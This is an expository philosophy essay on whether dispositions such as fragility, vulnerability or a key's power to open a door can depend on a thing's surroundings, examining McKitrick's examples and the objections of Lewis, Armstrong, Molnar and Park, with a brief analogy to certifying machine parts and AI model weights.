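# Extrinsic dispositions and whether safety depends on the environment

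## Dispositions, duplicates and intrinsic properties

A disposition is a property of being prone to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example, and others include solubility, elasticity and a person's irascibility. A fragile glass stays fragile wherever it is taken. A key's power to open a door seems different, because the key loses that power when a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key keeps its shape. This difference matters to anyone who certifies a part before knowing where it will be used. If the certified property is like fragility, inspecting the part can in principle establish whether the part has it. If the property is like the key's power to open the door, a change elsewhere can make the certificate false even though the part is physically unchanged.

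Philosophers disagree about whether the key really loses a disposition, and more generally about whether a thing's surroundings can help determine which dispositions it has.

### The marks of a disposition

Jennifer McKitrick, a philosopher who argued in 2003 that a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings, recognises dispositions by four marks. First, a disposition has a characteristic manifestation, the event it is a disposition towards, which for fragility is breaking. Second, it has circumstances of manifestation, the conditions that trigger this event in a thing that has the disposition, such as a sharp blow. Third, a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were the case, is typically true of things that have the disposition. For example, a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Fourth, speakers can refer to the disposition with a phrase of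 the form "the disposition to...", such as "the disposition to break when struck".

Fragility is less clear-cut than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises the questions of whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards counts as breaking, and whether twisting and shaking can trigger it as well as blows. These questions have no agreed answers, which is one reason philosophers distinguish everyday words such as "fragile", which leave the manifestation and its circumstances unstated, from longer phrases that state both. In *Dispositions and Powers* (2023), Friend and Kimpton-Nye start from three platitudes that cover much the same ground as McKitrick's marks, but they doubt that every disposition has a specific trigger. A loquacious person, for example, seems to need no particular prompt to talk.

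The counterfactual needs the word "would". Early attempts to define dispositions, which go back to Rudolf Carnap in the 1920s and 1930s, used the plain "if" of formal logic instead. A statement with that "if" is true whenever its condition never obtains. As Friend and Kimpton-Nye point out, an iron pot that nobody ever puts under stress would then count as no less fragile than a porcelain vase. Carnap himself saw this problem.

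Many philosophers later defined dispositions by the counterfactual alone, so that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. C. B. Martin attacked this definition with an imaginary machine, the electro-fink. In one setting, the machine makes a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct current at a touch because it is live, yet no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, remarks that a fast circuit-breaker does nearly the same job, so the case is less exotic than it sounds. A few philosophers still defend the definition, but the rest treat the counterfactual only as good evidence that a disposition is present.

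When a blow breaks a glass, the blow and some property of the glass together cause the break. Philosophers call that property the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things can have different bases, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules. David Armstrong held that a disposition is its causal basis, while Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that it is the further property of having some suitable basis or other. Lewis leans towards the second view but frames his account so that it works on either.

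A mask stops a disposition from manifesting without removing the disposition. The usual example is packing material around a glass, and an antidote masks a poison's disposition to harm in roughly the same way. The packing interrupts the process that would otherwise lead from the blow to the breaking but leaves the causal basis intact, whereas Martin's machine removes the basis. Sungho Choi, for one, rejects this description of the packed glass. He says that it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing.

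### The duplicates test

Whether a disposition depends on a thing's surroundings is a question about intrinsic and extrinsic properties. In *Extrinsic properties*, first published in 1983, Lewis (1999) gives shape, charge and internal structure as examples of intrinsic properties, which a thing has because of the way it is itself. His examples of extrinsic properties include being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of Carfax, a crossroads in Oxford.

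His test relies on perfect duplicates, two things that match in every internal respect. Perfect duplicates must share all their intrinsic properties, whatever surrounds them, but can differ in their extrinsic ones. A 500-kilogram steel block on Earth and its perfect duplicate on the Moon have the same mass, but the one on the Moon weighs about a sixth as much. By this test, mass is intrinsic and weight is extrinsic.

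The pair can also be one object at two different times. If nothing inside the object has changed, the later object is a perfect duplicate of the earlier one, and they can differ only in their extrinsic properties. Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates it with the death of Socrates, which made his wife Xanthippe a widow. His death was a real change in him but not, in itself, in Xanthippe, who could have been miles away. The dispute about dispositions is partly about whether an object can gain or lose a disposition through this kind of change.

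A relational property can be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is a relation between parts of the same person, and any duplicate of that person would have it too. The fit between two gears inside a gearbox is likewise intrinsic to the gearbox. A property also isn't extrinsic merely because its description mentions outside things. The phrase "disposed to break when struck by a hammer" mentions hammers, but it leaves open whether a glass could have that disposition in a world without them.

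A thing can also have an extrinsic property purely because of how it is in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the contrived example of being either made of tin or married. Every piece of tin has this property, and so does every duplicate of it, whatever its surroundings. The property is still extrinsic, because a married person could have an unmarried duplicate. So even if one object keeps a disposition in all surroundings, the disposition may still be extrinsic, since another object might have it only because of its surroundings.

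The test is circular, as Lewis admits: "The circles close." Intrinsic properties are those that perfect duplicates must share, and two things are perfect duplicates if and only if they have the same intrinsic properties. Someone who lacked both notions could not learn either from the other. The test also doesn't help when people disagree about what duplicates must share. Shape, for instance, seems intrinsic, but it may not be if an object's shape depends on the curvature of the space around it. Philosophers have proposed various ways out of the circle but have not agreed on one.

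The dispute about dispositions seems only slightly affected. Both sides can agree that a key lying untouched in a drawer keeps its intrinsic properties while a locksmith works on the door. They disagree about whether it therefore keeps its dispositions.

### The Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis and its denial

The view that dispositions never depend on surroundings is standardly formulated as the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis. In Lewis's formulation, if two things, actual or merely possible, are exact intrinsic duplicates and are subject to the same laws of nature, then "they are disposed alike". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Armstrong, D. H. Mellor, George Molnar and Alexander Bird among the philosophers who have accepted the thesis, and for a long time it was close to a default assumption.

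The clause about laws restricts the thesis to duplicates under the same laws of nature, so that it doesn't fail for an irrelevant reason. If the laws could have been different, there could be a universe in which a glass, when struck, gives way gently and springs back into shape. A perfect duplicate of an ordinary wine glass would not be fragile there, but because of the laws rather than its surroundings. Some philosophers hold that a property has its dispositions necessarily, so that negative charge could not exist without repelling negative charge. On their view, the laws governing charge could not have been different, and the clause is unnecessary. Lewis insists on it but grants that the matter is controversial. The clause is harmless for certification, since the laws are the same everywhere a part might end up.

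Lewis illustrates the thesis with a story about a sorcerer who takes a liking to one fragile glass, a perfect duplicate of the others from the same production line. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass except watch it, resolved to cast a spell the moment anything strikes it. The spell would change the glass and stop the breaking halfway. The glass would therefore not break if struck, so by the counterfactual definition of fragility it is not fragile. But the other glasses are fragile and this one matches them exactly, so by the thesis it is fragile too, and what protects it is a disposition of the sorcerer. Lewis describes the case as a tug-of-war between two attractive principles and judges that the definition "has the weaker pull". This judgment reports which principle he finds more compelling. Because he uses the thesis as a premise, the story gives someone who already doubted it little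 reason to change their mind.

He also builds the thesis into his own replacement for the counterfactual definition. On a slightly simplified version, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a trigger if and only if it has some intrinsic property that, if the trigger occurred and the thing kept the property for long enough, would join with the trigger to cause the response. He requires the property to be intrinsic because an extrinsic causal basis would allow duplicates to differ in their dispositions.

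To make the restriction plausible, Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, because Willie has the extrinsic property of having such a protector. Lewis thinks it would be wrong to say that Willie has a disposition that makes him dangerous. In his view, the disposition belongs to the brother, whose intrinsic properties would cause the harm.

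Lewis acknowledges that this verdict has an unwelcome consequence. Negative charge might have turned out to be an extrinsic property involving the surrounding aether, the medium that physicists once supposed to fill all space, and then electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. He would rather run that risk than say the wrong thing about Willie. A reader less attached to the thesis might instead conclude that electrons would then have had an extrinsic disposition.

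To deny the thesis is to claim only that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two perfect duplicates under the same laws could differ in whether they have a certain disposition. Someone who denies the thesis can agree that fragility, solubility and elasticity are all intrinsic. No number of such examples would establish the thesis, because a single sound counterexample would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the thesis, partly because of McKitrick's examples.

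### Manifestation and possession

Everybody in this dispute accepts that an object's surroundings affect whether its dispositions manifest. Sugar in a dry cupboard does not dissolve, but it is still soluble. Contact with water is therefore a circumstance of manifestation for solubility. Circumstances of possession are the conditions that must hold for an object to have the disposition at all. A disposition is extrinsic when its circumstances of possession include something outside the object. Needing something outside the object in order to manifest does not show that a disposition is extrinsic, since even the most ordinary dispositions need this, as when a fragile glass breaks because a hammer hits it.

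It can be hard to tell whether a condition is a circumstance of possession or of manifestation. A kettle is disposed to boil water when someone presses its switch, but during a power cut it will not. Mains current may be a circumstance of possession, in which case the kettle loses its disposition when a distant power station fails and regains it when power returns, and the disposition is extrinsic. Or current may be a circumstance of manifestation, like the pressing of the switch. The kettle is then disposed to boil water when someone presses the switch and current is available, and it keeps that disposition during the power cut. An observer would see the same things in either case. A defender of the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis can try the second kind of description on almost any proposed example of an extrinsic disposition, so it matters whether that description captures the disposition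 people had in mind or replaces it with another.

Engineers face the same boundary between a thing and its surroundings whenever they test a part. The component is the part being tested or certified, such as a machine's controller or an AI model's weights, the numbers produced by training that govern how the model turns inputs into outputs. The environment is everything else that affects whether harm results, including other parts, users and any defences. If a test covers only a model's weights, a filter that screens the model's answers is part of the environment, even if it runs on the same computer.

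The boundary between a component and its environment depends on which component is chosen. The brake pads are part of the environment when someone certifies a brake controller, but part of the component when someone certifies the whole car. The driver is part of the environment in both cases. Lewis notes that a thing may have an extrinsic property in virtue of the way some larger whole is. The controller would lose its power to stop the car if a mechanic took out the pads, so that power may be extrinsic to the controller even if the car's own power to stop is intrinsic to the car.

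## The key, the guarded city and other proposed examples

The case against the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis consists mostly of examples. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, set out five main ones, and she added a sixth in 2003. She took the key from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker and the example of weight from Stephen Yablo. About each property she asks whether it is a disposition and whether it is extrinsic. Her answers all fit one form of argument, in which P stands for the property in question:

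- P has the marks of a disposition (the marks premise).
- Perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature can differ in whether they have P (the duplicates premise).
- So P is an extrinsic disposition.

P is extrinsic by definition if the duplicates premise is true. The marks premise shows only that P is probably a disposition, because McKitrick uses the marks as rules of thumb, on which a property with enough of them is probably a disposition. Someone could therefore accept both premises and still reject the conclusion by insisting that dispositions must also be intrinsic. McKitrick replies that the dispute would then be about a word, since there would still be a group of properties just like dispositions except that they are extrinsic.

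P also has to be the same property in both premises. Many phrases for dispositions have more than one reading, and an argument that uses a different reading in each premise proves nothing.

### The key to the front door

Shoemaker observes that a key on his key chain has the power to open locks of a certain design and the power to open his front door. The key would lose the first power only if someone changed the key itself, for instance by filing down its teeth, but it would lose the second if a locksmith fitted a different lock to the door. Shoemaker borrows Geach's term and calls the power to open the front door a "mere-Cambridge" power.

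The power to open the front door has all four marks. Its manifestation is the door's opening, and the circumstances of manifestation are someone inserting the key and turning it. The counterfactual "if someone turned the key in the lock, the door would open" is typically true of a key with this power, and "the disposition to open this door" refers to it. The key on Wednesday is a perfect duplicate of the key on Monday, because it lay in a drawer throughout. It would have opened the door on Monday but would not on Wednesday, after the locksmith's visit on Tuesday.

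The dispute is mainly over the duplicates premise, since hardly anyone denies that the key has some disposition to open things. A defender of the thesis can say, however, that this disposition is the power to open locks of a certain design, and that mentioning the front door is just a roundabout way of referring to it. McKitrick answers with a variation in which the locksmith alters the lock and also recuts the key to match. The key no longer opens locks of the old design, but it still opens the front door. In Shoemaker's story the key keeps its power over the design and loses its power over the door, while in this one it does the reverse. If each power can disappear while the other remains, they are two powers, and mentioning the door is not just another way to describe the power over the design.

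This seems to me a good but incomplete reply. It establishes that there are two properties and that the one involving the door is extrinsic, but whether both are dispositions still depends on the marks. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, holds that the key's only relevant disposition comes from its shape and solidity, which the locksmith doesn't change.

### Rigid and non-rigid readings

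McKitrick's 2003 example of the contents of a pocket shows the ambiguity in such phrases. Suppose her pocket holds sugar cubes and a jug of water stands on the table. The water is disposed to dissolve the contents of her pocket. She then replaces the sugar with a steel coin. Whether the water still has the disposition depends on what "the contents of my pocket" means.

On a rigid reading, the phrase refers to those particular sugar cubes wherever they go. The water is still disposed to dissolve them, even though they now lie on the table. On a non-rigid reading, the phrase refers to whatever is in the pocket at the time. The water itself has not changed, but it has lost the disposition because it cannot dissolve a steel coin. Both readings satisfy the marks premise, but only the non-rigid reading satisfies the duplicates premise and so gives an extrinsic disposition.

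The same choice arises with almost every example in this dispute. A defender of the thesis offers a rigid reading, on which the object keeps its disposition when its surroundings change. McKitrick usually agrees that the object has that disposition, but says it also has another, described by the non-rigid reading, which it can lose.

A rigid reading has to fix the relevant features of the outside thing as well as its identity. "My front door" already refers rigidly to one particular door, yet the key can lose its power to open that door if the door gets a new lock. The example yields an intrinsic disposition only if the speaker also fixes the design of the lock. Likewise, if someone coated the sugar cubes in wax, the water might no longer be disposed to dissolve them. McKitrick notices this difficulty in the case of poison. Cyanide taken to a planet whose inhabitants feed on it would still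 be poisonous to humans, so being poisonous to humans looks intrinsic. But if a genetic change made every human immune, cyanide would apparently stop being poisonous to humans without itself changing. She concludes only that this property "might turn out to be extrinsic after all".

McKitrick does not count every case in which an unchanged object behaves differently in a new place as an extrinsic disposition. A. D. Smith proposed in 1977 that a sturdy wooden block taken to Neptune might shatter when an astronaut knocked it to the ground, and that it would have become fragile merely by being there. McKitrick objects that "fragile" changes its meaning partway through. On Earth, the block was already disposed to shatter when dropped in Neptune's conditions, and on Neptune it is still not disposed to shatter when dropped in Earth's conditions, so it has neither gained nor lost a disposition by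 moving.

McKitrick's own examples survive the same treatment only if "fragile", as people ordinarily use it, carries a fixed set of background conditions, roughly the way things usually are around here, while "able to open my front door" depends on whatever lock is on the door. This claim about usage is plausible. It also suggests a repair to Smith's example. If a speaker introduced the phrase "disposed to break when dropped in the conditions around it", the block would acquire that property on arriving at Neptune, and by McKitrick's standards the property would be an extrinsic disposition. She can accept this, but it means that extrinsic dispositions are easy to produce by choosing a suitable phrase.

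### Weight

Yablo's example of weight lets us express the two interpretations in numbers. He assumes that, by definition, an object has a certain weight if and only if it is disposed to depress a properly constructed scale so that it shows that weight in the local gravitational field. McKitrick compares this with a disposition to produce a certain reading in a field of some fixed strength. The scale should be a spring scale, which responds to force, because a balance compares the object with standard masses and would give the same result everywhere.

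The force on the scale is the object's mass multiplied by the strength of the gravitational field, W = mg. The field strength is about 9.81 newtons per kilogram at the Earth's surface and 1.62 at the Moon's. A 70-kilogram body therefore weighs about 687 newtons on Earth (70 × 9.81) and about 113 newtons on the Moon (70 × 1.62). If one of two perfect duplicates is on Earth and the other is on the Moon, their dispositions compare as follows.

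| | Reading in the local field | Reading in a field of 9.81 N/kg | Reading in a field of 1.62 N/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body on Earth | 687 N | 687 N | 113 N |
| Body on the Moon | 113 N | 687 N | 113 N |

The duplicates differ only in the local reading. At a given field strength, the reading depends on mass alone, and duplicates have the same mass. The body on the Moon is still disposed to produce a reading of 687 newtons in a field of 9.81 newtons per kilogram, and it would do so back on Earth. Every body has one such disposition for each field strength and keeps them all wherever it goes. Its surroundings determine which of them matches its weight.

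The duplicates premise is secure here, given the non-rigid reading of "local". A critic might insist that "the local field" means the Earth's field, so that someone who weighs 687 newtons on Earth still weighs 687 newtons on the Moon. McKitrick grants that such a property exists but points out that people say an astronaut's weight changes. On Earth, speakers seldom need to choose between these readings, because the field hardly varies. A 70-kilogram body weighs only about 4 newtons more at the poles than at the equator.

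The marks premise is more open to question. Physicists usually treat weight as a force that acts on a body whether or not there is a scale under it, and a force is not obviously a disposition. McKitrick says that the argument does not depend on whether Yablo's definition captures what people mean by "weight", because the disposition to produce a certain reading in the local field exists whatever it is called, and duplicates can differ in it. One could object that this property is artificial, since anyone can manufacture such properties by choosing a phrase that shifts with context. A red cape, for example, is "disposed to provoke the nearest animal" when the nearest animal is a bull but not when it is a rabbit. McKitrick asks by what standard the disposition to provoke bulls would count as natural and the disposition to provoke the nearest animal would not. She also doubts that English has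 a single word for every disposition, though it does for the examples she turns to next.

### The guarded city

A city faces the threat of attack from the air. A foreign country builds, maintains and staffs a defense system of sensors and anti-aircraft weapons, all located outside the city's borders. While the system works, the city is invulnerable to air attack. If the foreign country withdraws its protection, the city becomes vulnerable, even if none of its streets or buildings has changed.

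Vulnerability easily meets the marks of a disposition. Its manifestation is harm, and the circumstance of manifestation is an attack. A vulnerable city would suffer harm if an enemy attacked it, and "vulnerable" can be paraphrased as "disposed to suffer harm as a result of an attack". This example has an advantage over the pocket and weight examples because it doesn't require anyone to invent a phrase or define a technical term.

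The defences are in a foreign country so that the city before and after they are switched off can count as duplicates. If they were inside the city, switching them off would change the city itself. A critic might reply that the defences are part of the city wherever they stand. McKitrick thinks this implausible for a foreign power's weapons, and even more implausible in a second example, in which bodyguards accompany her through Central Park at night. The bodyguards are not parts of her, and if they desert her, she becomes more vulnerable without any relevant intrinsic change. Lewis reaches the opposite verdict about Willie and his big brother.

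McKitrick's main evidence is that few people would call two cities equally vulnerable if only one had anti-aircraft defences, and fewer still would say this of a woman with bodyguards and her perfect duplicate walking alone. This seems to be strong evidence about how people use the word. But "vulnerable" has another use. People call newborn babies vulnerable however well their parents protect them, and she accepts that this use may describe how the babies are in themselves. Her claim requires only that one ordinary sense of the word be extrinsic.

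The choice of trigger also matters. If "attack" means that enemy aircraft set out for the city, the guarded city would be unharmed, because its weapons would shoot them down first. If it means that bombs land on the buildings, the guarded city would suffer as much as any other. McKitrick evidently uses the first sense, as do most people who ask whether a city is vulnerable to air attack. Someone who uses the second will say that the weapons only prevent the trigger from occurring. Others say that the city stays vulnerable despite the weapons, as a packed glass stays fragile. The example therefore depends on the duplicates premise, which is less secure here than in the case of the key.

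### Saturn and Bill Clinton

An astronomer announces that Saturn will be visible tonight for the first time this year. She means that people will be able to see it from here, given where the planets are. Clouds could make her announcement false without altering Saturn. In another sense, Saturn has been visible all year, because someone nearby could have seen it in good light with nothing in the way.

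McKitrick supports this second sense of "visible" by distinguishing "not visible" from "invisible". Things in a dark room are not visible, but they aren't invisible in the way electrons are. In the sense that contrasts with "not visible", visibility's manifestation is being seen, and its trigger is a suitable observer looking. The counterfactual "if a suitable observer looked at it, she would see it" is typically true of visible things. McKitrick is less sure that any phrase of the form "the disposition to..." matches the word exactly, but she doesn't think every disposition needs such a phrase.

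A defender can again offer a rigid reading, on which Saturn is always "visible from vantage point V", where V is a particular position in space. McKitrick replies that this is too specific. If Saturn is visible tonight and again in six months, it is visible from two different positions, because the Earth will have moved to the other side of its orbit. The astronomer means that people will be able to see it from wherever they are then.

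Another objection, which McKitrick credits to Steve Masterson, is that this kind of visibility is a compound of an intrinsic disposition to be seen in suitable conditions and the non-dispositional fact that the conditions are suitable. She accepts this analysis but says the compound can still be a disposition. She compares it to being both fragile and transparent, which may be dispositional even if transparency is not.

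On its own, that comparison would allow too many counterexamples to the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis. Being fragile and within three miles of Carfax, in Oxford, is also a compound property, and duplicates can differ in it, but it would be odd if moving a wine glass out of the city refuted the thesis. Being near Carfax, however, has no bearing on whether the glass would break if struck, whereas clear skies do affect whether an observer who looked would see Saturn. McKitrick could require that the outside condition affect whether the manifestation would occur. Saturn's visibility and the key's power to open the door would both meet that requirement.

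However, the marks premise is weaker for Saturn than for the key or the city. Saturn does nothing when someone sees it, and the relevant event takes place in the observer. Park concludes that visibility is not a disposition of Saturn at all. That goes too far if it assumes that a disposition must manifest in the thing that has it, since a remark's provocativeness manifests in the people it provokes. But Saturn contributes less to being seen tonight than a provocative remark contributes to its audience's anger, so it is easier to read the astronomer's statement as a report on viewing conditions.

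McKitrick's last main example is fame. When Bill Clinton was president, people who saw his face knew who he was. The manifestation of his recognisability is being recognised, and the trigger is roughly that he goes out in public undisguised. His recognisability also seems to depend on other people's memories. McKitrick says that if he had become a chicken farmer in Arkansas, he could have walked through Little Rock without anyone knowing him. On a rigid reading, the property is being recognisable to Americans of the twentieth century, and he would keep it even among strangers, whereas on a non-rigid reading it is being recognisable to the people around him, and he would lose it there.

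The duplicates premise has a problem here, as McKitrick acknowledges in a footnote, because "recognise" is a success word. A person can recognise someone as Bill Clinton only if that someone is Bill Clinton. If a perfect duplicate of him stood in the same crowd, the crowd would mistake the duplicate for Clinton, which does not count as recognising him. So Clinton and his duplicate would differ in this property even if their surroundings were exactly alike. That difference would come from which man is Clinton, so it would not be evidence about whether a disposition can depend on surroundings.

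The example can be saved in two ways. One is to compare Clinton today, among people who know him, with Clinton tomorrow, among people who have never heard of him, so that the duplicates are one man at two times. The thought experiment then has to stipulate that he makes the journey without any intrinsic change. The other is to replace "recognised as Clinton" with "taken to be Clinton", which does not imply that the crowd is right. A duplicate in Washington would be taken to be Clinton, but a duplicate in a village that had never heard of him would not. Either repair gives McKitrick the kind of case she wants, but departs somewhat from ordinary usage.

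McKitrick mentions other examples more briefly, including one that allows an especially clear comparison of duplicates. Egyptian hieroglyphics were indecipherable before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone in 1799 and became decipherable some time afterwards. A tablet that lay untouched in a vault for the whole period would have changed from indecipherable to decipherable. The example fits the marks of a disposition less clearly, because it is hard to state a precise counterfactual for decipherability. McKitrick admits this, but points out that the same is true of being shy or irritable.

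### Ranking the examples

The key is the strongest of the six examples. Its manifestation and trigger are definite, and the recut key gives a separate reason to think that the power to open the door differs from the power to open locks of a given design. Weight is second because it is the clearest case of duplicates differing, but it works as an example only if weight is defined as a disposition.

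The city's vulnerability is the most natural of the proposed dispositions and the one whose loss matters most. The city ranks only third because one can plausibly say that it keeps its vulnerability while the shield protects it. By contrast, few people, if any, would find it natural to say that the new lock hides a power that the key still has over the door.

The pocket example refutes the thesis as completely as the key does if its non-rigid reading describes a disposition. But the phrase is so contrived that a defender of the thesis can deny that it describes one and concede very little. The example is more useful for explaining the two readings than as evidence. Saturn's visibility is an ordinary property, but it is doubtful that it is a disposition of Saturn. Clinton's recognisability is the weakest example and has to be revised before it fits the argument.

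Having six examples adds less support than it might seem to, because they all have the same structure. In each, an outside condition varies, and what a non-rigid description picks out varies with it. A general reason to reject such descriptions, or to always count the outside condition among the circumstances of manifestation, would therefore threaten all six.

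## Arguments that every disposition is intrinsic

Some defenders of the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis argue for it directly, while others give general reasons for redescribing McKitrick's examples. Either kind of argument could defeat all six examples at once, however natural the examples sound.

### The glass in its packing

David Armstrong argued directly for the thesis in his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*. If someone wraps a brittle glass in protective packing, it would no longer break if struck, yet people don't say that it has stopped being brittle. Armstrong infers that brittleness is a matter of how the glass is in itself. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

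1. Packing a glass changes its surroundings but not the glass.
2. A change in a thing's surroundings cannot remove any of its dispositions.
3. So the glass is still brittle in its packing, although it would not break if struck.
4. So dispositions are intrinsic.

McKitrick objects that one of Armstrong's premises assumes his conclusion. In this reconstruction, that premise is that a change in surroundings cannot remove a disposition, which restates the thesis. Anyone who thinks a locksmith can take away a key's power to open a door by changing the lock already rejects it.

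Armstrong could drop that claim and treat the brittleness of the packed glass as a plain fact about how people use the word, which most people would grant. But he would then face McKitrick's other objection, that one example cannot support a conclusion about all dispositions. The same argument about the key would have to start from the observation that it can still open the front door after the locksmith's visit, and few people would say that it can.

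Together these objections defeat the argument. Adding solubility and elasticity to the list would not help, since philosophers use such properties as standard examples partly because they stay the same when an object is moved.

### The meaning of "disposition"

Another argument appeals to the concept of a disposition. Rom Harré and E. H. Madden proposed in 1975 that a thing has the power to do something if it will or can do it, in the appropriate conditions, in virtue of its intrinsic nature. If "disposition" means something similar, "extrinsic disposition" is a contradiction in terms, and no example could show that one exists.

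McKitrick answers that the standard philosophical account of dispositions contains no such restriction. In a passage Park quotes, she says that having a disposition "is not distinct from being prone to act in a certain way". The key was prone to open the door on Monday and was no longer prone to on Wednesday, whatever the reason for the change.

Harré and Madden's definition also excludes less than it seems to. The key opens the door in virtue of its shape, which is intrinsic. The definition excludes the key's power only if the key's intrinsic nature alone has to determine whether it has that power, and this stronger requirement is again the thesis that every disposition is intrinsic.

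If a locksmith changes the lock on a door, anyone who certified that the key could open the door has to withdraw the certificate. This holds even if a philosopher stipulates that every disposition is intrinsic and so calls the property the key lost something else.

### Molnar's reading of the key

The remaining objections concern the examples. George Molnar, who defended the thesis in a book published in 2003, held that the key has only one relevant disposition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, this is the disposition to open locks of the type now on the door. His objection has three premises:

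- The phrase "the disposition to open the front door" picks out this disposition, by mentioning a door that happens to have a lock of that type.
- A change of lock leaves the key able to open locks of the old type.
- The key has no other disposition that it could lose when the lock changes.

So the key loses no disposition. McKitrick replies with the case of the recut key. The key has the following powers in Shoemaker's story and in McKitrick's, where A is the old lock design and B is the new one.

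| | Monday | Wednesday, new lock | Wednesday, new lock and recut key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens locks of design A | yes | yes | no |
| Opens locks of design B | no | no | yes |
| Opens the front door | yes | no | yes |

The top and bottom rows differ on Wednesday in both stories, which refutes the simplest version of Molnar's reading.

A defender can improve the reading by treating "the power to open the front door" like "the mayor", which refers to different people as the office changes hands. On Monday, the phrase refers to the power to open locks of design A, and on Wednesday it refers to the power to open locks of design B. This version gives the right answer in every column and avoids the objection from the recut key. The key gains or loses a disposition only when someone files or recuts it.

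But the improved reading has the awkward consequence that the key on Monday and the recut key on Wednesday would share no relevant disposition, although each would open the same door. On Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's view, fragile things with different causal bases still share a single property, fragility. By the same reasoning, being able to open the front door is having some shape or other that would open it, a single property that the key can lose when the lock changes.

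The improved reading fits better with Armstrong's view that a disposition is its causal basis, since Armstrong already accepts that "brittleness" could have referred to a different property. The reading is therefore only as plausible as that view. If someone thinks that differently constituted things can share a disposition, the reading gives them no reason to deny this of keys.

### Intrinsic dispositions underneath

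The next objection is that although "able to open the front door" expresses a property of its own, that property does nothing. On this view, every supposed extrinsic disposition has an underlying intrinsic one, such as the key's power to open locks of a certain design, a body's disposition to press on a scale in a gravitational field of a given strength, or a city's disposition to collapse when bombed. Since the intrinsic disposition and the surroundings together account for everything that happens, the argument goes, the intrinsic disposition is the only real one, and the surroundings are not part of any disposition.

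McKitrick can accept nearly all of this. She claims that the object has an extrinsic disposition as well as the intrinsic one, and a property can be real even if it depends on another. For example, being a brother is a real property even though it depends partly on being male, which is intrinsic.

The objection therefore depends on the claim that the extrinsic disposition causes nothing. But philosophers have used nearly the same reasoning to argue that no disposition causes anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson reason that every disposition has a causal basis, that no other property of the object is needed to explain the manifestation, and that the disposition is a different property from its basis. They conclude that the disposition itself has no effect. On their view, a glass breaks because of its molecular bonds and the blow, and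 its fragility contributes nothing.

One can resist this conclusion. Jonathan Schaffer points out that an event often has more than one sufficient cause. When a large round rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough to break it. McKitrick has surveyed accounts of what makes a property causally relevant, and finds that the most plausible ones give no clear reason to think that dispositions are irrelevant to their manifestations. But even people who accept the argument of Prior and colleagues still say that glasses are fragile, so they cannot deny that the key has an extrinsic disposition on the grounds that the disposition would cause nothing.

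Armstrong's followers can say that fragility breaks the glass, because they identify fragility with the molecular bonds. McKitrick cannot identify an extrinsic disposition with an intrinsic basis, because the disposition can come and go while the basis stays the same. An extrinsic disposition might instead be identical with a relation, such as the match between the key's teeth and the pins in the lock, which seems to help explain why the door opens. Lewis would not count that relation as the key's causal basis, because he requires a basis to be intrinsic. But the underlying-disposition objection gives no independent reason for this requirement.

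### Gerrymandered properties

A gerrymandered property is an artificial combination of unrelated conditions. "Disposed to dissolve the contents of my pocket" can seem gerrymandered, since it combines a fact about water with a fact about a pocket. If only natural properties are genuine dispositions and extrinsic dispositions are all gerrymandered, then there are no extrinsic dispositions. Shoemaker took a related view of his own example of the key. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" does not express a genuine property, so he did not regard it as a counterexample to the thesis that every disposition is intrinsic.

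McKitrick's question about what makes a disposition natural is hard to answer in a way that separates intrinsic dispositions from extrinsic ones. Someone could invent the property of being disposed to break when struck with a spoon or to melt when heated by a laser. A wine glass and a wax candle could both have this property, and it would be intrinsic despite being odd. Vulnerability, which McKitrick counts as extrinsic, is an ordinary property with an ordinary name. The encyclopedia entry concludes that McKitrick's list makes it hard to dismiss her cases as spurious dispositions.

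The objection has more force against a stronger claim than McKitrick's. Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish dispositions from powers. They use "disposition" for whatever a true statement of the form "this is disposed to break" attributes to a thing, and accepting such statements does not commit a speaker to any particular theory about what the world contains. A power is a property that some philosophers posit to explain why those statements are true. Molnar's theory is about powers, which he holds to be objective, intrinsic and irreducible to anything non-dispositional, according to a review of his book *Powers* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

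It would be strange if the locksmith could add or remove any of the key's basic powers by working on the door, so Molnar can reasonably deny that this happens. But the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis covers every disposition, including everyday ones such as fragility that may not be basic powers. The gerrymandering objection therefore gives some support to the claim that all powers are intrinsic, but very little to the thesis. Someone who needs to know whether a key will open a door, or whether a safety device will stop a machine, is asking about dispositions in the broader sense, which doesn't require them to be basic powers.

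### Putting the old lock back

Park offers several further arguments. The first starts from the principle that a thing can have a disposition without manifesting it, which he takes from Armstrong and which McKitrick also accepts. Park observes that if someone put the old lock back, the key would open the door. He thinks this counterfactual is enough for the key to have kept its disposition, so he accuses McKitrick of contradicting herself when she says the key has lost it.

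There is no contradiction. The principle allows a thing to have a disposition it never manifests, as the key does on Monday, lying unused in its drawer, but it doesn't imply that a thing has every disposition it fails to manifest.

Park's counterfactual also proves too much. Any working key, including one cut for a house across town, would open Shoemaker's front door if someone fitted the matching lock. So if the counterfactual about the old lock shows that Shoemaker's key is still disposed to open the door, similar counterfactuals show that every working key is disposed to open it. Nobody uses "disposed to open the door" that way, and anyone who did couldn't use the phrase to say which key to take.

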